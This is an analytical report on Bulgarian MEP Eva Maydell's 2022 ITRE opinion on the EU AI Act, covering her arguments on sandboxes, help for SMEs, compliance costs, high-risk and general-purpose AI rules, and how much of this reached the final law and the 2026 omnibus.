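# Eva Maydell on AI regulation and European competitiveness

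## Maydell's role in the AI Act and the case she made in 2022

Eva Maydell is a Bulgarian Member of the European Parliament (MEP) from GERB, a party whose MEPs sit with the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) group. She first won her seat in 2014, at age 28, and is now in her third term. In technology policy, she is best known for her work on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. In 2022 she drafted the advice that Parliament's Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE) gave on the law. Since then she has commented on how the EU should carry out the law and on whether European technology firms can compete.

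In 2020 the EPP made Maydell its coordinator, or group speaker, on Parliament's special committee on artificial intelligence, a temporary body that studied AI and wrote a report on it. According to minutes from the European Parliament (2022), she voted for that report on 22 March 2022, less than three weeks after she put forward her own draft on the AI Act. The European Parliament's profile page, *Eva MAYDELL*, lists her as a full member of ITRE, a substitute on the economic affairs committee and vice-chair of the delegation for relations with the United States. The European Innovation Council's 2026 speaker biography, *Eva Maydell*, also describes her as the EPP's deputy spokesperson on industry policy.

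The same biography calls her "a lead negotiator" on the AI Act, which is true only in a limited sense because of how Parliament divided the work.

### Who decided what in Parliament

The European Commission proposes EU laws. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, each adopt a position on the proposal and then negotiate a common text. In Parliament, a committee works out the details, and one of its members, the rapporteur, drafts the committee's text and steers it through Parliament.

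The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and Parliament's committees then spent seven months arguing over who should lead. As Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021) reported, the leaders of the political groups ended the dispute on 1 December by splitting the lead between the internal market committee (IMCO) and the civil liberties committee (LIBE). Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, became the co-rapporteurs. Five other committees, including ITRE, gave opinions. Two weeks later, another Table.Media report, also titled *AI regulation* (2021), named Maydell as the member who would write ITRE's opinion. In her first public comment, she said the law "should benefit all: citizens, consumers and companies".

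An ordinary opinion lets a committee advise on a draft law but gives it little other influence. Under the May 2023 edition of Parliament's rules of procedure (European Parliament, 2023), an opinion on a draft law consists of amendments. The lead committee must vote on them but may reject them all, and the advising committee cannot then take rejected amendments to the full Parliament. The rapporteur for opinion, the member who drafts the advice, may attend the lead committee's meetings only as an adviser.

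ITRE had a stronger position than that. The text it eventually adopted, the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022), is labelled "Associated committee – Rule 57". Rule 57 covers proposals that fall within the remit of several committees. If an associated committee has exclusive competence, the lead committee must accept its amendments without a vote. If they share competence, the lead committee may reject the amendments, but the associated committee can then put them to the full Parliament.

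The best available list of the articles this covered comes from a law firm, not from Parliament. Taylor Wessing's *KI-VO* (2023), a one-page table of committee powers, gives ITRE exclusive competence over Article 15 of the proposal, on the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, and Article 55, on measures for small firms and start-ups. In March 2022, however, Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2022) credited only the legal affairs committee with exclusive powers and described ITRE as one of several advisers. The Rule 57 label supports the law firm on ITRE's status but does not settle the list of articles. If that list is right, ITRE could insist on its wording in those two articles, but IMCO and LIBE could reject its proposals on most of the rest, including the definition of AI and the duties for general-purpose AI.

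The committee shared these powers, and Maydell needed a majority in it. Her draft opinion is dated 3 March 2022. ITRE debated the file that month and adopted an amended version on 14 June by 61 votes to 2, as Agence Europe reported in *Eva Maydell's opinion report on artificial intelligence adopted in European Parliament committee* (2022). For example, Maydell's draft called on European companies to use AI to help reach carbon neutrality, and the members added that AI systems should themselves use less energy and fewer resources. Only the short justification at the front remained hers alone, because under the rules the rapporteur is responsible for it and the committee does not vote on it. It is therefore better evidence of what Maydell thought than ITRE's June amendments.

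The last stage was the trilogue, in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiate the final text. Under Parliament's rules, the lead committee's rapporteur heads its negotiating team, which must also include the shadow rapporteurs, the members who follow a file for each political group. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2024), a briefing from Parliament's research service, lists Deirdre Clune and Axel Voss as the EPP's shadow rapporteurs, but not Maydell. The rules allow others to join the team, and Taylor Wessing credits ITRE with an "extended role" in the negotiations without explaining it, so she may well have taken part in some of the talks. But Benifei and Tudorache were the co-rapporteurs and led for Parliament. The World Economic Forum's *Eva Maydell* is more exact in calling her the lead rapporteur "in the Industry Committee".

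### The law she was amending

The Commission modelled its proposal on EU product safety law. A manufacturer of lifts or medical devices has to show that its product meets certain requirements and put a CE mark on it. It may then sell the product anywhere in the EU. The AI Act applied the same logic to software and scaled the obligations to the risk. Madiega sets out four levels of risk.

At the top, the Commission proposed banning four uses of AI outright: manipulating people with subliminal techniques, exploiting vulnerable groups such as people with disabilities, social scoring by public authorities, and, with some exceptions, police use of "real-time" biometric identification in public places.

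The next tier down was high-risk AI systems, which firms could sell subject to conditions. A system could be high-risk because it was a safety component of a product that EU law already regulated, such as a car or a toy, or because it served one of eight sensitive areas listed in an annex to the proposal, such as law enforcement. The provider, the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, would have to manage risks, control the quality of its training data, arrange for human oversight and meet standards of robustness and cybersecurity. Before selling the system, the provider would have to carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system met these requirements. A provider that followed official European technical standards would be presumed to comply.

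Chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition systems were subject to a lighter duty of transparency. All other AI systems had no new obligations, though the Commission hoped firms would sign up to voluntary codes of conduct.

The proposal also included measures to help firms. National authorities could set up regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm develops and tests an AI system under a regulator's supervision for a limited time before selling it. Small providers and start-ups would get some further help. Maydell thought the proposal's support for firms was too limited.

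The law took another two years after ITRE's vote. The Council agreed its position in December 2022 and Parliament followed in June 2023. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023. Parliament approved it in March 2024 and the Council in May. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* gives Parliament's vote as 523 to 46, with 49 abstentions. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans were due to apply after six months, its rules for general-purpose AI models after twelve, and those for high-risk systems after two or three years. The AI omnibus, an amending law the EU agreed in 2026, has since delayed parts of that schedule.

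### More help in return for the obligations

Maydell made her case in two short texts in spring 2022: the opening justification of the European Parliament's *Draft opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022), and her 20 April article for The Parliament Magazine, *The best way to regulate artificial intelligence?* (Maydell, 2022). Both begin by backing the Commission. She welcomed its proposal, "especially the horizontal risk-based approach", meaning one law for all sectors with duties that increase with the danger. In the article she called safety "our main goal". She had objections, but she supported regulating AI, and much of what she wrote in 2022 is hard to reconcile with calling her a deregulator at the time.

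Maydell wanted "the right balance between freedom and supervision", and in the article she credited the proposal with keeping it. But she argued that firms taking on many new obligations should get something in return that helps them compete, and that the proposal "does not go far enough" in providing it. In her view, start-ups and small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) would feel this most, and a law that gave them so little would lose legitimacy. Her remedy in both texts was clearer guidelines, simpler tools and more efficient resources for coping with the rules.

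The draft opinion turns this into four objectives:

1. Stronger measures to support innovation, above all the regulatory sandboxes, with a focus on start-ups and SMEs.
2. A concise, internationally recognised definition of an AI system, together with "high but realistic" standards for accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and data.
3. More use of AI by industry, through social trust and a clearer division of responsibility between the firms that develop a system and those that use it.
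4. A law that lasts, with better links to the green transition and room for changes in the industry and in the power of AI.

Under the first objective, Maydell wanted small firms to have better access to sandboxes and a say in codes of conduct, in technical standards and on the new European board for AI. Under the second, she proposed a common European benchmarking authority to decide how to measure the accuracy that a standard might require of an AI system. The third rests on the claim that if developers and users cooperate and build compliance in from the start, legal uncertainty falls, trust rises and more companies adopt the technology. Under the fourth, she asked for expert advice and for the board to monitor market trends.

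Most of Maydell's general argument is about giving firms more help, which leaves their obligations unchanged. The adopted opinion also addressed the obligations themselves. Agence Europe's summary of it mentions "more realistic" requirements for data quality alongside support for small firms, and a more realistic standard may also be a lower one.

Neither of Maydell's two texts gives a figure for the burden of the obligations, though an estimate was available at the time. Madiega cites a study by the Centre for Data Innovation, which the briefing describes as representing large online platforms. The study put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies and other economists disputed such estimates. Maydell's argument does not depend on the €31 billion figure,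 because a small firm without a legal department plausibly finds a conformity assessment harder than a large firm does, whatever the total cost. But it is difficult to say how much help would have been enough without some idea of that cost.

### Bans, allies and enforcement

In the article, Maydell complained that "some are focusing on prohibiting AI by fear mongering". She recalled asking Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who leaked the company's internal documents, about this (a bracketed note in the article wrongly connects Haugen with Wikipedia). According to Maydell, Haugen replied that "we don't need bans, we need transparency and clear guidelines". Maydell added that prohibiting a technology rarely works as people expect.

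She was arguing only against additional bans, since she counted the proposal's own prohibitions among its merits. This argument is also the weakest part of the article. She did not say who the fearmongers were or which bans they wanted, and she gave no example of a prohibition that had gone wrong. Haugen was an authority on social media, while much of the dispute in 2021 and 2022 was about biometric surveillance. Civil rights groups wanted to ban its indiscriminate use in public places, and Madiega notes that the EU's own data protection authorities called for a general ban on AI that automatically recognises human features there. Transparency is a poor substitute for a ban in that case, because people who know that a camera is identifying passers-by still have to use the street. Lawmakers moved away from her position on this point, and the final AI Act bans more than the Commission had proposed,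 including the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases and, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

Her view of foreign policy is more tentative. Digital policy, she wrote, "is as much politics as it is policy", and the EU should consider how the AI Act would affect its relations with the United States and China. She thought the law could "mend or sever" relations with China, but did not predict which. She also thought international digital rules might ease mistrust between rivals and bring democracies together in a new alliance, but she did not discuss how those two aims can conflict.

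The draft opinion is more concrete about the United States. It argues for using the existing definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies that includes the United States. Maydell reasoned that if the EU wanted its law to become a global standard, "we cannot alienate our allies" by writing a different definition. Using the OECD's would also spare businesses from dealing with one meaning of "AI system" inside the EU and another outside it.

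She ended the article by warning that the EU had "again and again" made the mistake of thinking that writing a law was enough, when "implementing and enforcing it will be key". The AI Act, she argued, would need a long-term commitment from the member states and the Commission. Critics of the proposal also worried about enforcement. Several of the academics Madiega cites objected that most providers of high-risk systems would assess themselves, and that people harmed by an AI system would have no right to complain to a regulator. Maydell did not address either objection in her general case. She relied mainly on clear guidance and cooperation between firms and regulators to secure compliance, and her article proposed no new inspectors, budget or complaints procedure.

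## Regulatory sandboxes and help for small firms

In her opening justification, Maydell named access to sandboxes for start-ups and SMEs as "by far, one of the biggest focuses" of her draft. Sandboxes come from financial regulation. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, traces the idea to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which opened the first sandbox in 2016 on a model that the government's chief scientific adviser had taken from clinical trials. Firms could test new financial products on a small scale while the regulator watched and explained which rules applied. By 2024 Ahern knew of such schemes in 19 EU countries. Ivanova (2021), a Commission official, cited the success of existing sandboxes in finance, data protection and energy as one reason for including them in the AI Act, in *Regulatory sandboxes in the Artificial Intelligence Act*.

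### How a sandbox would have worked

Suppose a start-up is developing software that ranks job applicants, which the AI Act treats as high-risk. Under Article 53 of the European Commission's 2021 proposal, its government could choose whether to have a sandbox. If it did, one or more national authorities would set it up. The start-up would apply, and the authorities would decide whether to admit it, using EU-wide criteria that the Commission would write later. If admitted, the start-up would develop and test its software under a specific plan, with the authorities supervising directly. Because CVs contain personal data, the data protection authority would also take part.

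If the tests revealed a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights (say, that the software marked down older applicants), the start-up would have to fix the problem at once or stop testing until it had. It would remain liable for any harm to outsiders. The sandbox offered guidance on the rules but did not exempt the start-up from them, so it would still have to pass the ordinary conformity assessment before selling the software. The authorities would report each year to the Commission and the new European board for AI on what they had learned.

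Article 54 let participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only to develop AI for certain public interests, such as public health or fighting crime, so a recruitment tool would not qualify.

Article 55 of the proposal required member states to give "small-scale providers" priority access to sandboxes, run information campaigns for them and, where appropriate, open a channel for their questions. The term covered micro and small enterprises, which have fewer than 50 staff. Smaller firms also had to be charged lower fees for conformity assessments, in proportion to their size.

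### An EU sandboxing programme

Amendments 80 to 84 of Maydell's draft, which the European Parliament published in March 2022, would have involved the Commission in almost every step of running sandboxes. The Commission would have set up and supervised them with national authorities and taken over the annual reporting. It would also have had to create an "EU AI Regulatory Sandboxing Programme", which amendment 126 describes in a new Annex IXa.

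Most of the annex describes what participants would get. They could register their AI system provisionally, receive research support for compliance, and use existing EU test sites and centres of excellence. The programme would also give them documents on standards and certification, an online community, a portal for tenders and grants, and lists of European investors. Much of this is ordinary business support, which Maydell included to give firms a reason to join. She thought SMEs would gain most from the help with standards and certification because they cannot spend as much on compliance as large companies do.

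In a later phase, the programme would run two types of sandbox. "Physical" sandboxes would handle AI built into products, such as a robot that needs a test site, and "cyber" sandboxes would handle stand-alone software in shared virtual environments. Maydell argued that splitting them would make better use of equipment and expertise. The EU's Digital Innovation Hubs, local centres that help firms adopt technology, would provide a contact point where entrepreneurs could ask the authorities questions and get non-binding guidance.

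The programme would help develop software for testing and explaining a system's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so that firms could build in compliance from the start ("compliance-by-design" in the annex). The applicant-ranking start-up, for instance, could measure its system's error rates before finalising the design.

The Commission would launch the programme in phases, starting each one only after the previous one had succeeded, and would regularly assess whether the results justified the cost. These are sensible precautions for an untested scheme, but the annex does not define success or specify a budget or number of places.

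Maydell's main reason was the single market. With up to 27 separate national schemes, two authorities could give different answers to the same legal question, and firms could shop around for the most convenient one. She called this "cross-border arbitrage" and wanted the annex to set a minimum for every sandbox in the EU.

Her draft is unclear about who would be in charge. The justification for amendment 84 says the Commission would "centrally" run the programme, with room for national differences in liability law and insurance. But amendment 80 and the annex give the Commission only a "complementary role". Experienced countries would build on what they had, and the others could ask the Commission for expertise and resources. These provisions could be reconciled if the Commission set common rules and national authorities did the daily work. However, amendment 80 also puts sandboxes under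 the Commission's "direct supervision and guidance", while its justification lets each country decide how far to involve the Commission. If a country could limit the Commission's involvement, its sandbox might diverge from the others, which Maydell wanted to prevent. A month later, in her April article, she complained that sandboxes were too cumbersome, but a second layer of supervision was unlikely to make them simpler.

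### Paperwork, standards and fines

Amendments 85 to 91 replace "small-scale providers" with SMEs and start-ups throughout Article 55. This raises the size limit from 50 staff to 250, so medium-sized firms would also get priority in sandboxes. They may need it, but priority helps each firm less as more firms get it, and most European companies are SMEs.

Amendment 50 would have let SMEs replace the law's standard technical documentation with "any equivalent documentation meeting the same objectives", if the national authority approved. In her justification, Maydell said the standard list could be too cumbersome for SMEs, but warned that authorities would need the resources and expertise to check the alternatives. An official would also have to judge each firm's documents, and the firm could not be sure in advance that they would be accepted.

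She also wanted SMEs to have a say in the technical standards that bring a presumption of compliance. She argued that SMEs have too few seats in the bodies that write these standards, which makes the standards more likely to be unworkable for them. Amendment 89 directs member states to encourage SMEs to take part. Amendment 73 has the same aim but appears to contain a drafting error. As printed, it replaces the sentence that creates the presumption of compliance instead of adding to it, which would have removed the standards' main legal benefit. ITRE's final text covered SME participation in separate paragraphs and kept the presumption.

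Under amendment 90, member states should work with the Commission to direct existing funds towards SMEs' compliance costs, but the amendment doesn't specify a fund or an amount. The Commission had already told national governments to consider small firms' interests and economic viability when they set fines, and amendment 109 adds the firms' size. Under amendment 112, an SME that gave an authority incomplete information would have a month to complete it before facing a fine.

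### What compliance would cost

Maydell puts a figure on the burden in her justification for amendment 91, which she did not do in her opening justification. She cites the Commission's impact assessment, but the numbers are misprinted. The justification gives the cost of meeting the requirements as "6 000 - 7 0000 EUR", the conformity assessment as "3 5000 - 7 500 EUR", and the two together as "9 500 - 14 5000 EUR".

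The European Commission's proposal puts the first cost at €6,000 to €7,000 and the second, for the assessment, at €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of €9,000 to €14,500. Most of the errors in the draft are stray zeros, but its lower total of €9,500 is also wrong, because it would require a minimum assessment cost of €3,500 rather than €3,000.

The Commission assumed an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. As a share of that price, the cost is:

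- at the low end, €9,000 ÷ €170,000 ≈ 5.3%
- at the high end, €14,500 ÷ €170,000 ≈ 8.5%

Many firms would pay less than this, because most providers of high-risk systems would assess themselves. They would avoid the second cost, which Maydell describes as the price of having an outside body check the documentation. Without it, the share falls to about 3.5% to 4.1%. But Maydell points out that consultants, staff time and audits could push the cost up.

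The average also hides the burden on small firms, which was her concern. If the full cost stayed the same for a system worth €50,000, it would equal 18% to 29% of the price. A start-up with one customer cannot spread that cost over many sales, as a company that sells many copies can. The figures therefore give some support to her view that the law burdens small firms more, though they do not show that it would drive them out of the market. She concluded that "we need to hold even smaller players accountable for high-risk AI" and asked only that the Commission keep assessing the costs.

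### What became of her proposals

ITRE kept much of Maydell's sandbox plan but gave some of the lead role back to the member states. Her draft had put the Commission first, but in the opinion the European Parliament published in June 2022, national authorities would set up sandboxes "in collaboration with the Commission". The opinion kept Annex IXa as a "work programme" to help countries develop physical and cyber sandboxes, and added references to fundamental rights and the environment. The table tracks the main measures from her draft to the AI Act adopted in 2024.

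| Measure | Maydell's draft | ITRE's opinion | AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets up sandboxes | Commission with national authorities | National authorities with Commission | National authorities, with optional Commission support |
| Duty to have a sandbox | None | A recital calls for one as a "next step" | At least one per country, alone or shared |
| EU sandboxing programme | Yes | Yes, as a "work programme" | No |
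| Priority access | All SMEs | SMEs established in the EU | SMEs with an office or branch in the EU |
| Lighter documentation | Equivalent documents, if approved | No | Simplified form from the Commission |
| Say in standards | Yes | Yes, with EU funding | Yes |
| Existing funds for compliance costs | Yes | No | No |
| Regular cost reviews | Yes | Yes, with a report to Parliament and Council | In a recital only |
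| Fines | Must reflect size | No change | Lower maximum for SMEs |
| A month to complete information | Yes | No | No |

The biggest change to sandboxes, making them compulsory, came from Parliament's later position, which IMCO and LIBE prepared, rather than from Maydell. Her draft, like the Commission's proposal, left governments free to have none, and ITRE's members added the recital that called for a duty. ForHumanity's *Europe's AI Sandboxes* (2024) notes that Parliament's later position on sandboxes differed significantly from the Commission's. Article 57 of the adopted law required every member state to have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2026.

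Other similarities between Maydell's amendments and the AI Act are weak evidence of her influence. The Act requires the Commission to adopt common rules for sandboxes "to avoid fragmentation across the Union", which sounds like Maydell, but the 2021 proposal already provided for common rules. Members also tabled identical amendments. Parltrack's *4 Amendments of Tomislav SOKOL related to 2021/0106(COD)* shows that Sokol, a Croatian member of the EPP, proposed the same small change to Article 53(3) as Maydell's amendment 82. The final law also eases the rules on documentation and fines for SMEs, but by different means from those Maydell proposed. For most breaches by a provider of a high-risk system, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Large companies face the higher of the two and SMEs the lower, so an SME with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000. This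 limit helps such a firm far more than a reminder to consider its size. ITRE's opinion had dropped Maydell's amendments on both subjects, so they cannot have reached the law through that opinion.

The wording on SMEs is better evidence of Maydell's influence. She asked member states to foster "the participation of SMEs in the standardisation development process". ITRE inserted "and other relevant stakeholders" after "SMEs", and Article 62 of the AI Act repeats the phrase with that addition. Maydell also wrote that medium-sized firms "may sometimes lack the legal resources and training necessary" to understand and comply with the law. ITRE narrowed this to firms that had recently outgrown the small category, and recital 143 uses almost the same words for the same group. Both passages had a plausible route into the Act because, if the law firm's table of committee powers is right, IMCO and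 LIBE had to accept ITRE's amendments to Article 55, which became Article 62. These provisions are minor, and a recital creates no duty, but they are the clearest signs of her drafting in this part of the law.

The AI omnibus has since brought the law nearer to her plan. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) allows but does not require the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) to set up an EU-wide sandbox, with priority for smaller firms. The sandbox would cover only the systems that the AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, and AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. A start-up that builds its product on another company's model would normally have to use a national sandbox, whereas Maydell's programme would have been open to it as well as to start-ups that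 develop their own models.

The omnibus also extends several SME benefits, such as the simplified documentation form, to small mid-caps, which are companies that have outgrown the SME category but have fewer than 750 staff. All SMEs, not just the smallest, may now set up a simpler quality management system. The reasoning is close to Maydell's concern in 2022 for medium-sized firms without enough legal help, but the similarity alone does not show that it came from her.

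### Whether sandboxes would help

It is unclear how many countries have a working AI sandbox in 2026. The omnibus moved the deadline for having one to 2 August 2027, and took effect only six days before the original deadline. Ahern surveyed all 27 member states in June 2025, when they were still preparing. Some were probably behind schedule, because the omnibus lists the late establishment of national authorities as one reason for its delays, and a sandbox cannot open without an authority to run it.

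Ahern agrees with much of Maydell's diagnosis. She warns that national sandboxes could interpret the AI Act differently and that firms could engage in "sandbox arbitrage", almost the same danger Maydell described three years earlier. She proposes a more modest remedy, in which the Commission and the AI board issue rules and guidance to keep national sandboxes consistent. She does not argue for a centralised sandbox. The AI Act already gives the Commission the power to issue such rules, and the omnibus widens it to cover how authorities govern sandboxes and cooperate. If those rules work, Maydell's case for joint supervision by the Commission would be much weaker.

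There is little evidence that sandboxes promote innovation, and Ahern finds little empirical research on their effects. Studies of the financial sector link sandboxes to more venture capital investment, but they may not be the cause, since countries may open one when their technology sector is already growing. Regulators give mixed reports on whether sandboxes increase competition. Sandboxes are also expensive to run and help only the few firms admitted. The World Bank, which Ahern cites, found that innovation hubs and other forms of advice may reach far more small firms, and reach them faster. On that evidence, the contact points in Annex IXa might have done more for the average start-up than the sandboxes.

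Sandboxes also depend on firms wanting to join, and Ahern identifies three reasons they might not: they may worry about confidentiality, the authority cannot relax the law for them during testing, and they leave without a presumption that their system complies. A firm that follows the official standards gets that presumption without joining a sandbox. The AI Act does offer participants some benefits. SMEs generally take part free of charge, and a firm that follows the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is safe from fines under the Act. Maydell had seen that firms would need an incentive, but she mostly proposed services, such as test facilities and lists of investors. The guidance from her contact points would have been non-binding, so a start-up could have followed it carefully and still failed its conformity assessment.

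## High-risk and general-purpose AI, from the 2022 draft to the final law

Maydell designed her sandbox and SME measures to help firms meet their obligations. Other amendments in her draft changed the obligations themselves, mostly relaxing them. Six days after the date on the draft, Europe.Table published *AI* (2022) with a headline saying that she "wants to weaken requirements". The headline fits her amendments on data, accuracy, fines and general-purpose AI, although she also tightened the text in a few places.

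### The definition of AI

The Commission defined an AI system as software that uses at least one technique from an annex and produces outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions. The annex listed machine learning, systems built on logic and coded knowledge, and statistical methods. Amendment 25 in the draft that the European Parliament published replaces this definition with the OECD's 2019 wording, which defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have defined.

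Maydell said her version was narrower than the Commission's and would not cover ordinary software, but this is doubtful. The Commission's text covered a program only if it used a listed technique. Hers says AI systems "can be" developed with one, so the list no longer excludes anything. Her version could therefore cover a spreadsheet that forecasts next month's sales, since that is arguably a machine-based system that makes predictions.

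Her version also leaves "content" out of the list of outputs. A program that writes text or draws pictures does not obviously predict, recommend or decide anything, so the amendment made it less clear whether the law covered generative AI, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Requirements for high-risk systems

The Commission required the data used to train and test a high-risk system to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Maydell objected that no data set is entirely free of errors, that the rule could give people a false sense of a system's reliability, and that incomplete data can still be valuable. Under Amendment 49, providers would instead use "best-efforts" to ensure that their data is relevant, representative and properly vetted for errors and gaps.

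She was right about errors, since any large collection of CVs will contain typing mistakes and missing dates. But her amendment applies the "best efforts" standard to the whole sentence, not just to errors. If a hiring tool had learned mainly from men's CVs, its provider could reply that it had tried to find more from women, a defence the Commission's text would not have allowed.

The Commission wanted human overseers to "fully understand" what a system can and cannot do. Amendment 55 changes "fully" to "sufficiently". Maydell argued that overseers need to know enough to notice when something goes wrong, and that small companies could not always master every detail of machine learning. This is a reasonable correction, since hardly anyone fully understands a large neural network. She also added a requirement that organisations using a high-risk system choose overseers with the necessary "competence,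 training and authority".

Article 15 of the proposal called for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity without saying how to measure it. Under Amendment 58, the new European AI board would work towards Maydell's benchmarking authority, which would bring together national measurement institutes such as France's Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais. A common method would have been useful because two providers might both claim 90% accuracy for their hiring tools when one had compared its results with recruiters' past choices and the other with how well people later did the job.

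However, Maydell also lowered the level that the authority would measure. Amendment 57 requires "reasonably expected" accuracy, and amendment 59 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, where the Commission had written "resilient". Amendment 62 makes a list of protections against attacks optional by changing "shall" to "may".

She also limited regulators' access to source code. Under the proposal, an authority could see a system's code if it gave reasons and needed the code to check whether the system complied. Amendment 104 requires the authority to first exhaust every other means of checking, or show that they are insufficient, and gives "a force majeure situation" as an example of when it might need the code. Force majeure usually means an extraordinary event such as a flood, which has little to do with whether an AI system complies.

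The Commission had proposed the same maximum fine for breaching the data rules as for using banned AI, €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. Maydell considered breaches of the data rules less serious, and Amendments 110 and 111 would have moved them to the general maximum of €20 million or 4%. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the limit would have fallen from €60 million to €40 million.

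### Which systems count as high-risk

The Commission's list of high-risk uses included AI for recruiting and managing staff. Amendments 120 and 121 remove advertising vacancies and allocating tasks from that list. Maydell argued that screening CVs against very generic requirements is less risky than letting AI make the final decision to hire or fire someone.

Her text does not draw that line, because it still lists the screening of applications. But it also requires recruitment to be the system's "sole purpose", so a provider might have avoided the rules by selling its CV filter in a package that also planned staff training. Task allocation can also do harm. For example, the app that assigns jobs to a delivery courier largely determines the courier's pay for the day.

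Amendment 33 is stricter than the proposal because it requires a provider who is unsure how to classify a system to treat it as high-risk if it could harm health, safety or fundamental rights. But amendment 117 applies a similar test to every listed use, which would count as high-risk only if it posed such a risk. Both amendments refer to the fundamental rights "of users", and the proposal defines a user as the organisation that operates the system. In recruitment, the user is therefore the employer, even though the applicant is most at risk.

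Maydell was also stricter on deepfakes, which she called a "tremendous danger to democracy and fundamental rights". The Commission's proposal already required people who publish them to disclose that they are artificial. Amendment 79 requires them to do so "clearly and explicitly", which she said meant not hiding the notice in general terms of business. Amendments 64 and 72 require a system's automatic records to be kept for at least six months, where the Commission had asked only for an appropriate period.

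Amendment 101 probably contains a mistake. The Commission planned a public EU database of high-risk systems, and Maydell wanted one for general-purpose AI. Her amendment replaced the Commission's paragraph instead of adding to it, so the database would have covered only general-purpose systems. Another article would still have required providers to register their high-risk systems there. She gave no reason for removing high-risk systems, and she praised public oversight elsewhere in the draft.

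### Article 28a and general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI fitted the Commission's proposal badly. Most duties depended on a system's intended purpose, and a model that can translate, summarise and answer questions does not have a single purpose. Maydell's solution, in amendment 69, was a new Article 28a with five paragraphs:

1. Selling or using a general-purpose system does not by itself bring it under the AI Act. Its provider must register it in the EU database and help users with technical expertise, but only on design and development, and with full respect for trade secrets.
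2. Anyone who sells such a system under their own name, or uses it, for a purpose that the Act regulates becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.
3. The same applies to anyone who builds it into a regulated system, even without modifying it.
4. Open-source systems follow the same rules.
5. Codes of conduct must include provisions on general-purpose AI that take account of new technology and the effects on start-ups and SMEs.

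Slovenia had already proposed most of this in a very similar article in November 2021, when it held the presidency of the Council. Maydell added the registration, the technical help and the codes of conduct.

Suppose the start-up builds its applicant-ranking software on a language model rented from a large technology firm. The firm trained the model on billions of web pages, without recruitment in mind. Under Article 28a, the model is outside the Act until the start-up gives it the purpose of ranking applicants. The start-up then becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all the duties of one, including the rules on training data.

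But the start-up did not choose the training data and may never see it. If the model ranks women lower because of something in those web pages, the start-up can test for the effect and try to correct it, but only the large firm can change the data and retrain the model. Under paragraph 2, even a small employer that used a general chatbot to rank applicants would become the provider.

Maydell's main argument was that the maker of a general-purpose system cannot meet requirements that are based on an intended purpose. She also wanted European businesses to be able to compete, and warned against "stifling off an industry" with rules before it had matured.

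Her draft is inconsistent about the technical help. Under the article, providers "shall work with users", but in her justification she says she is not mandating the exchange and leaves it to "market principles". If the justification is right, the start-up would have depended on the goodwill of a much larger supplier.

SME Europe, a business group linked to the EPP, records the main objection in *AI Regulation and its Impact on SMEs*, its account of a debate it held. Irina Orssich, a Commission official, set out the argument that users may be unable to comply because, unlike the original providers, they were not involved at every step from the initial design. Another speaker, Johann Svane Jensen, warned that cumbersome rules would stop ideas from becoming products.

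Maydell had seen the problem, since her draft says that the burden should not fall "solely on SMEs and start-ups". Her argument about purpose is partly right. The large firm cannot measure how accurately its model ranks applicants if it does not know anyone will use it that way. But it can describe its training data and test for common kinds of bias before anyone buys the model, and her argument does not justify excusing it from those tasks.

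### What ITRE adopted in June 2022

ITRE's opinion of 14 June contains 83 amendments, compared with 126 in the draft. The committee removed Article 28a, and the version published by the European Parliament proposes nothing else on general-purpose AI. The committee also dropped Maydell's amendments on human oversight, the list of high-risk uses, deepfake labels, source code and fines. It gave no reasons. Maydell had acknowledged that her draft also dealt with "broader issues", so members may have wanted to stay within the committee's remit. Members of every political group voted for the shorter text, and the two votes against came from The Left.

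The committee moderated much of what it kept. It put "content" back into the definition of AI and replaced the benchmarking authority with non-binding guidance from the AI board. It kept the duty to make an effort on data, now worded as "best possible efforts", but restored the compulsory protections against attacks and added more. It also kept the high-risk database and asked organisations to register how they use high-risk systems.

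### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and general-purpose AI soon became the most disputed part of the law. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work for six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter had more than 26,000 signatures by April, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers fear AI moving too fast, call for global oversight*.

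Maydell and eleven other MEPs, including both co-rapporteurs, responded with their own letter, a "call to action" from the European Parliament (2023). They disagreed with some of the "more alarmist statements" but accepted that powerful AI needed "significant political attention". They also promised rules within the AI Act for foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Thirteen months earlier, Maydell had proposed leaving general-purpose systems outside the Act. The Jerusalem Post reported that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, was delighted with the reply and said of the charge of alarmism that MEPs could "think whatever they want as long as they do the right thing".

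IMCO and LIBE agreed their text on 11 May 2023. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) describes the new duties for foundation model providers as perhaps the text's most significant change from the earlier drafts. Providers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data, test and register their models, and document them for the firms that build on them. Parliament adopted this position on 14 June.

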